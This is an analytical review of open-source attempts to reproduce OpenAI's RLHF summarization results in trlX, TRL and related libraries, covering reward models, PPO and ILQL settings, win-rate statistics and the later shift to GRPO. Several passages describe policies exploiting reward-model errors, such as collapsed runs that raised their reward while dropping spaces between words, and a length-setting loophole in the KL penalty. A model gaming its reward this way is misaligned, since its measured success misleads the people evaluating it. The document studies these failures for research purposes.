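The variance after subtraction is smaller than v only if the correlation c is above 0.5. Subtraction removes 60 percent of the variance at a correlation of 0.8 and adds 60 percent at 0.2. The correlation is high if scores vary mainly from post to post, and low if they vary mainly with the quality of the individual summaries.

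A good value function can predict from the post alone whether its summaries tend to score high, which removes the difference between posts without subtracting the reference summary's score. But its input doesn't include the reference summary, so it can't predict whether the Reddit user wrote a good one. CarperAI's reward falls as the reference gets better, which adds noise to the credit for every token the policy wrote. The subtraction is therefore most likely to help early in training, while the value function is still poor, and to hurt later. CarperAI's value function had no training on the rewards at the start, so the subtraction was probably more useful to it than it would have been to OpenAI's.

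The method also requires a human summary for every PPO prompt, whereas OpenAI could use posts whose summaries it had not filtered for quality. The reward function in the January post scores the reference summary again each time its Reddit post comes up, which doubles the reward model's computation. Storing one score per Reddit post would avoid this.

By their 2023 paper, Havrilla and colleagues were dividing rewards by a running estimate of their standard deviation, without subtracting the mean. They report in the main text that this significantly improved performance, but call the gain small in the appendix. Unlike subtraction, division changes the best policy. With rewards divided by 2, a KL coefficient of 0.05 has the same effect as 0.1 on the original rewards.

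### PPO on the development set

According to the December report on Weights & Biases, CarperAI took its PPO prompts from the development set and chose the final model by its mean reward on the same set. One reason to avoid the training posts was that the SFT model had already learned from their human summaries, so its behavior on them might not be typical of new posts. But the development set has only 6,447 posts, and OpenAI had more than 40 times as many. A run of 1 million episodes, as long as OpenAI's, would go through CarperAI's prompts 155 times.

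Using the same posts for training and selection makes the mean reward look better than it would on new posts. A separate set of prompts would fix that, but choosing the model by its reward would still be a problem. The checkpoint with the highest reward may be the one that most exploits the reward model's errors, as OpenAI's experiments with weaker KL penalties had shown. OpenAI also selected models on validation posts, but it set aside 1,913 of them for this purpose and left them out of its evaluations.

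CarperAI did not use its test set in any of this, so the ROUGE scores on it are unaffected. The released policy may also be unaffected if it came from a later run. The January post describes the filtered TL;DR dataset as the data for both supervised training and PPO, without mentioning the development set. For their 2023 paper, Havrilla and colleagues drew prompts from both the supervised data and the comparison data.

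### Reward-model accuracy

CarperAI published the reward model's accuracy only as charts, without giving the numbers in the text of either post. The best available guide to what such a model can achieve is *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, which used the same 92,858 comparisons. Its 6.9-billion-parameter reward models chose the labeler's preferred summary in 68.9 percent of validation pairs, and its 1-billion-parameter models did so in 62.8 percent. OpenAI's 6.7-billion-parameter model had reached about 70 percent on summaries from its supervised models.

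The validation data make these figures hard to compare. They contain 241 pairings of the models and people that wrote the summaries, while the training data contain 47, so many validation pairs compare sources that were never paired in training. The 6.9-billion-parameter models' accuracy ranged from 63 to 77 percent, depending on the batch of labels. CarperAI's code evaluates only the first 10,000 of the 83,797 validation pairs. If the file is ordered by batch, accuracy on those pairs could be several points above or below the overall accuracy.

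The reward models' accuracy also depends on how clear the choice was. The same paper found 79.5 percent accuracy at a rating of 1, 58 to 59 percent at ratings of 4 and 6, and 76.5 percent at 9. OpenAI's labelers used a nine-point scale that ran from a strong preference for one summary to a strong preference for the other, so a 1 was as confident as a 9 and the uncertain choices were in the middle. The paper mistakenly treats 1 as very low confidence and describes the high accuracy there as surprising.

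### ROUGE and reward before and after PPO

The figures for the policy come from a model card that the Hugging Face user shubhamshinde proposed for the released model in *Create README.md*. The card links to trlX's summarization example and names five of the developers. CarperAI does not seem to have adopted the card, since its *openai_summarize_tldr_ppo* has none.

| | SFT model | After PPO | Change |
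|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 33.4 | 32.3 | −1.1 |
| ROUGE-2 | 12.5 | 10.9 | −1.6 |
| ROUGE-L | 26.1 | 23.8 | −2.3 |
| Average ROUGE | 24.0 | 22.3 | −1.7 |
| Average reward | 2.729 | 3.291 | +0.562 |
| Reward Δ | −0.181 | +0.411 | +0.592 |

After PPO, the policy's overlap with the human summaries was 3 percent lower for single words and 13 percent lower for word pairs. The policy still used many of the same words as the human summaries but combined them differently.

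The drop is too large to be explained by chance in the choice of test posts. If CarperAI scored all 6,553 test posts, and ROUGE-1 has a standard deviation of about 12 points across posts, the difference of 1.1 is about five standard errors. This calculation leaves out variation between training runs, and the card gives results for only one run.

The card does not define "Reward Δ". It is probably the average difference between a model summary's score and the human summary's, because calculating the human summaries' average score this way gives nearly the same result from both rows, 2.91 and 2.88. If so, the reward model scored the SFT model's summaries 0.181 below the human ones on average, which corresponds to a predicted 45 percent chance that a labeler would prefer the SFT model's summary. It scored the PPO policy's summaries 0.411 above the human ones, which corresponds to a 60 percent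 chance.

That 60 percent is close to the 61 percent that OpenAI's smaller policy achieved with labelers, but it is a prediction from the reward model used to train the policy, so it is probably too high. Summary length may explain part of any overestimate. Stiennon and colleagues found that when people improved a summary by shortening it, their 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the improved version higher only 62.6 percent of the time, while human judges preferred it 76.4 percent of the time. CarperAI's reward model was trained on judgments from the same labelers and may have the same bias, but the card gives no summary lengths.

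On ROUGE, the January post on Weights & Biases claims only that CarperAI's scores fell after PPO, as OpenAI's had. That is correct, but at higher sampling temperatures OpenAI's RLHF models scored above its supervised ones. Its 2019 policy with a supervised start had also scored above the supervised model. The direction of the change therefore depends on the setup, and the post does not give the sampling temperature it used.

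A fall in ROUGE is also weak evidence of success because a failed run can produce one. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, two runs with 1-billion-parameter models ended at KL divergences of about 50 and 85 nats. They had higher reward than the other runs, even after the KL penalty. But GPT-3.5, used as the judge, chose their summaries over the human ones less than 20 percent of the time, and the policy had begun to omit the spaces between words. Such text shares few words with any human summary, so its ROUGE would fall while its reward rose, as in CarperAI's table. CarperAI's drop is small enough to make such a collapse unlikely, but it doesn't show that the summaries got better.

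CarperAI acknowledges in the post that ROUGE does not capture human preference, then presents samples from both models and leaves readers to decide which are better. It reports no human evaluation, although human preference was the main result of the paper it set out to recreate. An easier check was available because OpenAI had released its 1.3-billion-parameter policy and reward model. CarperAI could have used that reward model, which its own policy had not trained against, to score its summaries and OpenAI's on the same Reddit posts. Havrilla and colleagues did not publish human judgments of trlX's summaries until December 2023.

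## trlX: human judgments of Reddit summaries across model sizes

CarperAI's GPT-J run had produced ROUGE scores and rewards but no evidence that people liked its summaries. For the trlX paper of December 2023, Havrilla and colleagues trained models of 440 million, 1.4 billion, 6.9 billion and 20 billion parameters on the TL;DR task, using both PPO and the offline method ILQL. Annotators compared each model's summaries with those of the SFT model of the same size. They preferred the PPO summaries in more than 70 percent of comparisons at the two largest sizes.

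The paper's abstract describes such win rates as "comparable to the original works". For summaries, the original work is OpenAI's 2020 paper, which compared its policies with human-written summaries instead of supervised models, so the two papers' percentages measure different things.

### The experiment

The SFT models started from pretrained Pythia models. The paper gives the number of Reddit posts used for supervised training as 129,772. This is probably a typo for 129,722, the combined size of the dataset's training, development and test splits. If the SFT models had trained on all three splits, they would have seen the human summaries of the posts used in the evaluation.

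A single reward model, based on GPT-J, scored the summaries of every PPO policy, whereas OpenAI had matched the reward model's size to the policy's. At the rate of improvement OpenAI measured, a 440-million-parameter reward model would have been about 7 points less accurate than one the size of GPT-J. The smallest trlX policy therefore trained against a much more accurate reward model than it would have in OpenAI's design, while the largest trained against one a third its size.

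PPO trained 8 layers of each policy, which was a quarter of the layers at 6.9 billion parameters and less than a fifth at 20 billion. In the film-review runs, freezing all but two layers had hurt the larger models more, so training only 8 layers may have limited the 20-billion-parameter policy most.

Annotators read posts from the test set and chose between two summaries of each. They also rated the summaries' coverage, clarity and inconsistency from 1 to 7. At each model size, they compared PPO with the SFT model and ILQL with the SFT model, but not PPO with ILQL.

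Apart from the PPO results at the two largest sizes, the only figure in the text is "greater than 10% win-rates" for both methods at most sizes. A 10 percent win rate would mean losing most comparisons, so the figure probably means 10 points above an even split, or 60 percent. In a parallel experiment on Anthropic's helpful-dialogue data, both methods won at least 60 percent of comparisons with the SFT model at every size.

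### How ILQL works

Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues developed ILQL to combine the simplicity of supervised training on existing texts with the ability to optimize a chosen reward (*Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*, 2022). They tested it on GPT-2 small, and the largest trlX model has about 160 times as many parameters.

ILQL trains a language model to make two extra predictions at each token. Q(h, a) is the reward still to come if token a follows the text so far, h. V(h) is the reward still to come from h if the continuation is a good one. Training minimizes the sum of two losses:

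loss for Q = ( R + γ V(h′) − Q(h, a) )²

loss for V = w ( Q(h, a) − V(h) )², where w = τ if Q(h, a) > V(h), and 1 − τ otherwise

R is the reward at this token, and h′ is the text with token a added. The first loss makes Q agree with the value of the position the token leads to. The second makes V an average of the Q values of the tokens in the data, weighted toward the higher ones if τ is above 0.5.

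Suppose two tokens follow h equally often in the data, one with Q = 1 and the other with Q = −1. The loss for V is lowest at V = 2τ − 1. With τ = 0.5, V is 0, the ordinary average, and with τ = 0.9 it is 0.8, close to the value of the better token. The token before h gets credit for leading to a position from which a good continuation is available, even if half the writers in the dataset continued badly. This lets ILQL combine a good opening from one text with a good ending from another, whereas supervised training on only the best texts would discard the first text.

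To generate text, Snell and colleagues take a model fine-tuned on the same data, ρ, and adjust its probability for each token:

π(a|h) ∝ ρ(a|h) exp( c ( Q(h, a) − V(h) ) )

The multiplier c sets the strength of the adjustment. With c = 4, if one token's Q is 0.5 higher than another's, the ratio of its probability to the other's is multiplied by e², or about 7.4. V(h) matters in training but doesn't affect the choice of the next token, because it is the same for every candidate. The formula closely resembles the one for PPO's ideal policy, with c in place of 1/β.

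Q values can be badly wrong for tokens that never followed similar text in the data, and a large multiplier would amplify those errors. ILQL therefore includes a third loss, the ordinary next-token prediction loss applied to Q, which raises the Q values of tokens in the data relative to all others.

Havrilla and colleagues started ILQL from the pretrained models instead of the SFT models because the supervised stage had brought little benefit. Their comparison between ILQL and the SFT model is therefore between two ways of training the same pretrained model, while PPO trains the SFT model further.

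### Labels of +1 and −1

ILQL needs a reward for every text in its dataset. trlX's developers gave each preferred summary +1 and each rejected one −1. The supervised data contain one human summary per post, with no rejected alternative, and these summaries presumably also received +1. According to the paper, which gives no measurements, this labeling worked better than using their reward model's scores.

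Havrilla and colleagues believe the reason is that the reward model sometimes scores the rejected text higher, while the ±1 labels always match the human choice. Reward models of this size misrank about three in ten validation pairs. The human choices are also noisy, but a reward model trained on them adds its own errors. Stiennon and colleagues report that OpenAI's labelers agreed with each other on only 72 percent of the training comparisons.

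The ±1 labels may also help because reward-model scores vary from post to post for reasons unrelated to summary quality. CarperAI had subtracted the human summary's score in its GPT-J run for this reason. With ±1 labels, every pair averages 0, so two summaries can't both be rated highly just because their post is easy.

The drawback is that the labels ignore the quality of the other summary in the comparison. A decent summary that lost to an excellent one gets −1, and a poor summary that beat a worse one gets +1. If a summary has probability p of winning its comparison, its average label is 2p − 1, so ILQL trains the model to write summaries that would probably have beaten the alternatives in OpenAI's dataset. Those alternatives varied in quality because OpenAI had collected them from several generations of models.

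### ILQL compared with PPO

ILQL's win rates were slightly lower than PPO's. The paper describes ILQL's compute use as a "fraction" of PPO's but gives no computing times for either method on this task. ILQL plausibly needs much less compute, because it skips PPO's slow sampling step and, with ±1 labels, needs no reward model.

The ILQL models wrote distinctly shorter summaries than the PPO and SFT models. This may be partly because ILQL learns to write from summaries like those in OpenAI's comparison data, where the median length is 32 tokens for preferred summaries and 30 for rejected ones. PPO can learn to write longer summaries if the reward model scores them higher, as OpenAI's reward models tended to do.

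OpenAI's labelers had favored longer summaries, which makes ILQL's result more impressive. trlX's annotators often preferred the ILQL summaries even though they were shorter than the SFT model's. The paper does not correct for length. If its annotators also favored longer summaries, a correction would raise ILQL's win rate and could close its small gap to PPO.

Havrilla and colleagues use the annotators' ratings to attribute the preference for ILQL's summaries to better coverage of key points. The ratings are weak evidence for this explanation, because the same annotators also chose the better summary, and someone who likes a summary overall may rate every aspect of it higher.

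### The precision of the win rates

The paper's text and captions don't give the number of comparisons or mention error bars, and they describe the posts only as coming from a subset of the test prompts. By contrast, OpenAI's 2020 paper shows error bars of one standard error throughout.

If annotators judged 100 pairs for each model, a win rate of 70 percent would have a standard error of 4.6 points and a 95 percent interval from about 61 to 79 percent. That would be enough to show that PPO beat the SFT model, but not to rank PPO above ILQL. Distinguishing a win rate of 70 percent from one of 65 percent at two standard errors takes about 700 comparisons for each method. Comparing PPO and ILQL directly would have been more efficient. These calculations leave out differences between training runs, and the paper doesn't mention repeating any run with another random seed.

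The annotators' reliability also affects win rates. Suppose careful judges would prefer a policy's summary in 80 percent of pairs. If annotators picked the wrong summary 10 percent of the time, the measured win rate would be 74 percent. With a 25 percent error rate, it would be 65 percent. In OpenAI's main evaluation, labelers agreed with each other 73 percent of the time. The trlX paper reports no agreement rate, and the annotator instructions in its appendix cover only the dialogue task.

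### Two different baselines

The paper's chart of win rates includes a line for OpenAI's result. According to the caption, the line is "included for reference" and shows the win rate of OpenAI's 6-billion-parameter model over human-written summaries, while trlX's bars show win rates over SFT models of the same size. Even with this explanation, readers will naturally compare the heights of the bars and the line.

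A simple model of preferences shows why that comparison fails. As in the reward model's loss, the function σ converts the difference between two sources' quality scores into a win rate. If human summaries score 0, OpenAI's larger policy scores 0.85, because it beat them about 70 percent of the time, and OpenAI's 13-billion-parameter supervised model scores −0.28, because it beat them 43 percent of the time. The table adds three hypothetical trlX models, each scoring 0.9 points higher than its own SFT model.

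| | SFT score | Policy score | Policy's win rate over SFT model | Policy's win rate over human summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2020 | −0.28 | 0.85 | 76% | 70% |
| trlX with a weak SFT model | −1.00 | −0.10 | 71% | 48% |
| trlX with an SFT model like OpenAI's | −0.28 | 0.62 | 71% | 65% |
| trlX with a strong SFT model | 0.30 | 1.20 | 71% | 77% |

All three trlX policies would have a bar just above OpenAI's line at 70 percent, so the bar alone can't distinguish them. One loses to the human summaries, one beats them a little less often than OpenAI's policy did, and one beats them more often.

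The table's comparable figure for OpenAI is an estimated 76 percent win rate over a supervised model. The estimate is rough because it uses a supervised model twice the policy's size and assumes that a single score explains people's choices. Still, it suggests that trlX's "more than 70 percent" could be in the same range as OpenAI's improvement over supervised training.

The earlier GPT-J run also provides some indirect evidence about the strength of trlX's SFT models. Its reward model's scores implied that the SFT model would win about 45 percent of comparisons with human summaries, which is close to the figure in the third row. But this prediction was for a different model, and no annotators tested it.

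Having annotators compare the PPO summaries with the summary each test post's author wrote would have settled the question without additional models. Havrilla and colleagues explain that they chose same-size baselines partly to show that RLHF helps even small models. Their design suits that purpose, because a small policy might lose to the human summaries and still clearly improve on its SFT model.

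### Settings that disagree

Anyone who wants to repeat the run will find different values in different parts of the paper.

| Setting | Main text | Appendix |
|---|---|---|
| KL coefficient β for PPO | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| Learning rate for supervised training | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Batch size for the reward model | 32 | 64 |
| Layers in PPO | 8 trained | 8 frozen |

The appendix's default values apply "unless otherwise noted", so the main text should take precedence where it describes the summarization runs. This is probably right for the learning rate, because the higher value matches the paper's dialogue models. It is less clear for the KL coefficient. According to the appendix, the penalty can be weaker for dialogue but is important for summaries, yet the main text gives 0.005 for both tasks.

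The choice of the coefficient β could change the policy considerably. The ideal policy scales a text's probability by a factor of exp(r/β), so halving β squares that factor. If one summary's scaled reward is 0.02 higher than another's, its probability relative to the other rises 7.4-fold at β = 0.01 and 55-fold at β = 0.005. The appendix also lists a KL target of 6, which suggests an adaptive controller. If the summarization runs used one, the starting value of β would matter less in a long training run.

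A badly chosen supervised learning rate produces a weak SFT baseline, and PPO may then win more comparisons just by making up for the poor supervised training. OpenAI chose its rates from sweeps of at least seven values. It used 2.83 × 10⁻⁵ for its 6.7-billion-parameter model, which is between trlX's two values, and 6.35 × 10⁻⁵ for its 1.3-billion-parameter model. The trlX paper gives one rate for all four sizes, so some of its SFT models were probably closer to their best performance than others.

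The paper doesn't give the number of PPO steps for the summarization runs or the KL divergences that the policies reached, so another team couldn't check whether its own policies had moved as far from the SFT model. The paper also refers to a table of ROUGE scores that is missing from the appendix. It reports only that the SFT model scored slightly higher on ROUGE than the PPO model.

The library's code was also changing during this period. According to trlX's release notes, reproduced on the open-source software index Ecosyste.ms, version 0.6.0 corrected the KL value passed to the adaptive controller. Version 0.7.0 fixed a bug in PPO's log-ratio and began computing the mean KL over whole sequences. The paper doesn't name the version behind its results, so even the right coefficient may have a different effect in the final release.

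### Competing claims to be first

Havrilla and colleagues describe their examples as the "first known open-source replications" of several well-known RLHF models. For the TL;DR task, their evidence supports the claim that they replicated OpenAI's method. They released code and models for all three of OpenAI's stages, and annotators preferred summaries from the larger PPO models to those from the SFT models used to initialize them. This evidence doesn't establish that trlX's summaries were as good as OpenAI's or that people preferred them to human-written ones.

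The chart also can't show whether trlX reproduced OpenAI's finding that larger policies write better summaries, because it compares each policy with its own SFT model. Suppose the smallest SFT model scores −1.5, the largest scores 0, and PPO adds 0.9 to each. Both policies then win 71 percent of comparisons with their SFT models, and the chart looks flat. Against human summaries that score 0, the small policy would win 35 percent of comparisons and the large one 71 percent.

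In March 2024, *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* claimed to be the first open reproduction of this scaling behavior. It trained policies of three sizes, using four random seeds for each, and compared their summaries against the same human-written ones. The best 6.9-billion-parameter policy won nearly 80 percent of the time. Testing several sizes and seeds can support a claim about scaling, but GPT-3.5 judged the summaries, so the 80 percent is not directly comparable with the 70 percent that OpenAI's policy achieved with human labelers.

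The two claims are compatible because trlX was the earlier open implementation with human judgments, while the 2024 paper was the earlier open test of whether win rates over a fixed baseline rise with model size.

### The end of trlX's development

Development of trlX stopped soon after the paper appeared. The repository was created on October 3, 2022, and Ecosyste.ms records the last change on January 8, 2024, a month after the conference. A later Ecosyste.ms record lists 337 commits (saved changes to the code) by 57 contributors, none of them from the year before that record. Users were still reporting problems, and 99 issues remained open. CarperAI's project page has no notice that development has ended.

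## TRL: from a summary reward model to a full Reddit summarization run

TRL, which outlasted trlX, covered the TL;DR task in two steps. By early 2023, CarperAI had already taken GPT-J through all three of OpenAI's stages, but TRL offered only the second, the reward model. Hugging Face's *Summarization Example* lists a script that trains a reward model on summary comparisons, along with a configuration file for models too large for a single GPU. A full PPO run followed after Hugging Face rewrote TRL's PPO trainer.

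### A reward model with 60 percent accuracy

Hugging Face reports that a small GPT-2 trained with the script reached "slightly over 60%" validation accuracy, "which is aligned with results from the paper", meaning OpenAI's 2020 paper. It doesn't specify which results. OpenAI's 1.3-billion-parameter reward model agreed with labelers on 65.8 percent of pairs written by a supervised model of the same size, and accuracy rose by 1.8 percentage points with each doubling of model size. GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters, about 3.4 doublings fewer. OpenAI's trend therefore predicts an accuracy of

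65.8 − 3.4 × 1.8 ≈ 59.7 percent

for a model of that size, so the claim holds for GPT-2 small.

It doesn't hold for a larger model. The example also gives a command for GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and Hugging Face's *gpt2-xl-summarization_reward_model* records a run whose batch settings match that command. The table compares that run with two runs of GPT-2 small, from Hugging Face's *gpt2-summarization_reward_model* and *gpt2_summarization_reward_model*.

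| Reward model | Validation accuracy | Accuracy predicted by OpenAI's trend | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, first run | 60.1% | 59.7% | 0.747 |
| GPT-2 small, second run | 60.2% | 59.7% | 0.738 |
| GPT-2 XL | 61.6% | 66.2% | 1.288 |

A model with twelve times as many parameters was only 1.5 points more accurate, instead of the predicted 6.5. Part of the shortfall may come from the validation data. In the 2024 reproduction with Pythia models, 1-billion-parameter reward models reached 62.8 percent on OpenAI's released comparisons, also below the trend, by about 2 points. Another possible cause is that Hugging Face's sample commands start from plain GPT-2, although it advises users who want to follow the paper closely to fine-tune the model on summaries first.

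The losses suggest overfitting as well. A model that gives both summaries a 50 percent chance has a loss of log 2, or 0.693. All three runs ranked most pairs correctly but had a higher loss than this, so they must have been very confident in many of their wrong choices. A model that always gave its choice a 96 percent chance and was right 62 percent of the time would have the same loss as GPT-2 XL. The run lasted five epochs, long enough for a model of this size to memorize many of the labelers' choices.

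This overconfidence would also weaken the KL penalty. A 96 percent prediction corresponds to a score difference of about 3.25, while a realistic 62 percent corresponds to 0.47. If PPO used the inflated scores without rescaling them, differences in reward would be about seven times as large, so the same β would restrain the policy about a seventh as much.

GPT-2 small was less overconfident, but its accuracy was low for a reward model. ROUGE, which counts words shared with a human summary, matched the labeler's choice on 57.7 percent of OpenAI's pairs from the 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model. GPT-2 small seems to have been only slightly better than that, though the comparison is rough because the validation pairs differ.

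### From single steps to a whole run

TRL's original PPO trainer updated the policy one batch at a time. The user's code drew the prompts, sampled the continuations and obtained the rewards, then passed all three to the trainer. The inputs Hugging Face lists for this trainer include a policy, a reference model and a dataset, but no reward model. By June 2024, Hugging Face had added a second trainer, described in *PPOv2 Trainer*, which runs the entire loop.

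| | Original trainer | Rewritten trainer |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling continuations | User's code | Trainer |
| Calculating rewards | User's code, by any method | Trainer, using a reward model |
| Value function | Extra output layer on the policy | Separate model |
| Running the training | One call per batch | One call for the whole run |

TRL's maintainers deprecated the original trainer in version 0.11 to give all the library's trainers the same interface, according to the release notes on NewReleases, a site that tracks software versions. Users of the supervised and DPO trainers already supplied a model and a dataset and started training with a single call. Version 0.12 removed the original trainer and gave its name, PPOTrainer, to the new one, according to the same site.

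The shared name can mislead anyone repeating older work, because "TRL's PPOTrainer" in a 2023 paper refers to a different program from the one in current releases. Von Werra's film-review notebook, for example, calls the original trainer, so users need TRL 0.11.4 or earlier to run it as written.

The rewrite also made the PPO trainer less flexible. The original accepted any number as a reward, but the new one requires a neural network as the reward model. It also takes only one tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens), so the policy and the reward model have to share a vocabulary. Von Werra's classifier is based on DistilBERT, which splits text differently from GPT-2, so it would not work with the new trainer without changes.

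In return, users have fewer chances to make mistakes in the loop. The trainer's sampling settings cover the temperature, the length limit and the token that ends a summary, but not a minimum length, the setting that had opened a loophole in the KL penalty. The trainer can also subtract a fixed amount from the score of any summary that doesn't end by itself. Hugging Face recommends this penalty, which had helped the Pythia policies learn to stop.

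### The TL;DR benchmark

Hugging Face based the new trainer on the 2024 Pythia reproduction and tested it on the same task, using that project's SFT and reward models. The benchmark therefore tests only the PPO stage. The policy was the 1-billion-parameter Pythia, the closest in size to OpenAI's smaller policy. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, judged the summaries.

| | TRL benchmark | OpenAI's smaller policy, 2020 |
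|---|---|---|
| Policy | Pythia, 1 billion parameters | GPT-3-style, 1.3 billion parameters |
| SFT and reward models | Ready-made, from the Pythia reproduction | OpenAI's own |
| PPO episodes | 1 million | 1 million |
| KL coefficient β | 0.05, the default | 0.05 |
| Judge | GPT-4o mini | Hired labelers |
| Compared with | Probably the human summaries | Human summaries |
| Supervised model's win rate | 33.0%, at the same size | 43%, with 13 billion parameters |
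| Win rate after PPO | 64.7% | 61% |

Hugging Face doesn't say what the models' summaries were compared with. Human summaries are most likely, because the Pythia reproduction used them as its fixed baseline. But the two TRL figures add up to 97.7 percent, so they could also come from a direct comparison between the SFT model and the PPO policy, with a few undecided cases.

The two readings imply different gains from PPO. If both models were compared with the human summaries, the simple preference model used for trlX's win rates scores the SFT model 0.71 below those summaries and the PPO policy 0.61 above them. The PPO policy would then beat the SFT model in about 79 percent of direct comparisons. If the figures already come from a direct comparison of the two models, the PPO policy won about 66 percent of the decided cases.

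Under the first reading, PPO clearly improved the summaries as judged by GPT-4o mini. Hugging Face gives no sample size, but even with 100 comparisons per model, the rise of 31.7 points would be nearly five standard errors. It's unclear whether human readers would see as large an improvement. OpenAI's labelers preferred longer summaries, and a model used as a judge may share that preference or have others. Hugging Face doesn't report how long the summaries were or whether it compared GPT-4o mini's judgments with people's.

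The 3.7-point lead over OpenAI's policy therefore doesn't show that TRL's summaries were better, because a change of judge could easily move a win rate by that much. Hugging Face could have used GPT-4o mini to judge summaries from OpenAI's released policy as well. The benchmark also reports only one run. Two PPO runs at this size had collapsed in the Pythia reproduction, so one success doesn't show how often the method works.

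A rising reward can't rule out failure, since those collapsed runs ended with a higher reward after the KL penalty than the healthy ones. The trainer logs this figure, and in its debugging tips Hugging Face advises users that it should keep rising if training works as intended, so a fall is still a warning sign.

The trainer also logs sample summaries, which can reveal problems that the reward doesn't reflect. Hugging Face shows one for a post by a 22-year-old who has been with a girlfriend for five years and now has feelings for a friend. The summary, which scored 3.9, mentions the friend and the writer's desperation but omits the girlfriend, so the writer's dilemma is missing. A second summary, which scored 6.8, describes how the writer responded to a mother's loud television by playing "Gangnam Style" at full volume, but omits that the mother then shut off the internet. Both summaries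 end on their own. Their scores aren't directly comparable because the posts differ.

### PPO's place in TRL in 2026

TRL's maintainers have since moved the PPO trainer from the stable core to an experimental module, where anything may change or disappear in any release without notice. Hugging Face's *Releases* lists the move around version 0.26. In about August 2025, before the move, von Werra and colleagues still introduced the library as a tool for supervised fine-tuning, PPO and DPO. In the August 2026 version of that sentence, they name GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) in place of PPO.

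The distinction became more important with version 1.0, which Hugging Face announced on March 31 in *TRL v1.0* (2026). From that version on, the maintainers promise stability for the core trainers, which cover supervised fine-tuning, DPO, reward modeling, GRPO and RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out). They decide which experimental methods to promote by weighing how much each is used against the work of maintaining it. Their next candidates did not include PPO, but did include KTO, which learns from single texts labeled good or bad, and several methods for training one model to imitate another.

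By September 10, TRL had reached at least version 1.14, which Dirhoussi (2026) used for a new GRPO feature in *Async GRPO with LoRA across HF Jobs*. PPO is still available. Hugging Face documented the PPO trainer and its TL;DR benchmark for version 1.9 in July, and the August list of trainers from von Werra and colleagues labels PPO experimental.

Hugging Face's announcement describes a two-stage shift away from PPO. First, DPO and related methods removed the reward model, the value function and sampling during training. GRPO then brought sampling back for tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a program can often check the answer in place of a learned reward model. Von Werra and colleagues also say GRPO is more memory-efficient than PPO.

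GRPO and RLOO save memory by dropping the value function. Instead, they sample several texts for the same prompt and compare each one's reward with those of the others. Suppose three summaries of a Reddit post receive rewards of 2, 4 and 6. RLOO subtracts the average of the other two from each reward, which gives advantages of −3, 0 and 3. GRPO subtracts the group's mean of 4 and, in its usual form, divides by the standard deviation of 2, which gives −1, 0 and 1.

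This comparison within a group also solves the problem CarperAI tried to solve by subtracting the human summary's score. If the reward model scores every summary of one post 5 points too high, the extra points cancel. The method needs no human summary, but the policy has to generate several summaries of each post.

It is less clear from TRL's own material whether the newer methods produce better summaries. Hugging Face quotes the RLOO paper's claim that its methods outperform both PPO and DPO. The version 1.0 announcement gives no results for TL;DR, and its case for GRPO rests mainly on tasks with checkable answers. A Reddit summary has no such answer, so training on this task with GRPO or RLOO still requires a reward model or another judge of quality.

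The GRPO trainer also accepts ordinary Python functions as rewards, which restores some of the flexibility that PPO lost in the rewrite. A film-review experiment like von Werra's would now fit more naturally there than in the PPO trainer. Researchers who want to repeat OpenAI's method can still use TRL's PPO trainer, but they should record the exact version because a later release may change or remove the trainer.

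## Which of OpenAI's settings the libraries kept, changed or dropped

The developers of all three libraries started from PPO as OpenAI had described it but copied different parts of the setup. The table compares OpenAI's main runs with TRL's film-review notebook, RL4LMs' IMDB runs and the trlX paper's summarization runs. A blank cell means neither the paper nor the published example documents the setting.

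| Setting | OpenAI, 2019 | OpenAI, 2020 | TRL | RL4LMs | trlX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 1.41 × 10⁻⁵ for style, 7.07 × 10⁻⁶ for summaries | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ (1.3B), 7 × 10⁻⁶ (6.7B) | 1.41 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Learning-rate decay | To zero | Linear | None set | None | |
| Texts per batch | 1,024 or 512 | 512 or 256 | 256 | About 27 | 256 |
| Texts in the whole run | 2 million | 1 million | About 20,000 | About 1,300 | |
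| KL coefficient β | 0.15 at the start for style; 0.1 or 0.03 for summaries | 0.05 | 0.2 at the start | 0.1 at the start | 0.005 or 0.01 |
| Adaptive KL controller | For style only | No | Yes | Yes | Appendix lists a target of 6 |
| Discount γ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 or 0.99 | 1 |
| Value function | Shares the policy's network | Separate, starts as the reward model | Shares the policy's network | Separate, starts as the language model | Shares the policy's layers by default |
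| Reward scaling | Scores set to mean 0 and variance 1, then whitening | Human summaries average 0 | None in the example | | Division by a running standard deviation |
| Advantage scaling | Whitening | | Whitening | | Normalization by batch |
| Dropout | Off | | | Off | |
| Sampling | Temperature 0.7, or 0.5 for news | | Temperature 1 | 50 likeliest tokens | |
| Text without a proper ending | Reward of −1 | Probably a reward of −1 | No rule | No rule; always 48 tokens | |
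| Adam's epsilon | TensorFlow's formula | | PyTorch's formula | PyTorch's formula | PyTorch's formula |

The last row gives a formula because these sources don't state the number used in the runs.

Later projects have mostly kept OpenAI's discount factor of 1 and its practice of training without dropout. RL4LMs got better results on film reviews with a discount below 1, but the 2024 Pythia reproduction, *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, used γ = 1 and disabled dropout in all three stages. Dropout disturbs PPO's ratios and makes the log-probabilities used in the KL penalty change from one calculation to the next.

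### Learning rate and batch size

OpenAI's 2019 paper gives a learning rate for the policy but doesn't mention that the code lowers it to zero over the run. Huang, Liu and von Werra found this when they rebuilt the code for *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*. TRL's notebook used the paper's starting rate without a schedule, and Hugging Face's later version of the same trainer made a schedule optional. If the decay is linear, the average rate is half the starting rate, so a policy trained at a constant rate can move about twice as far in the same number of updates. With a constant rate, the learning rate also doesn't shrink the later updates. None of these projects tested the schedule separately.

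The exact learning rate seems to matter less. OpenAI chose its 2020 rates from small experiments and extrapolation. The Pythia reproduction used 3 × 10⁻⁶ for every stage and model size, which is a fifth of OpenAI's rate for its smaller policy and less than half the rate for its larger one, yet the reproduction's win rates still rose with model size. trlX's 5 × 10⁻⁶ falls between the two projects' rates for large models.

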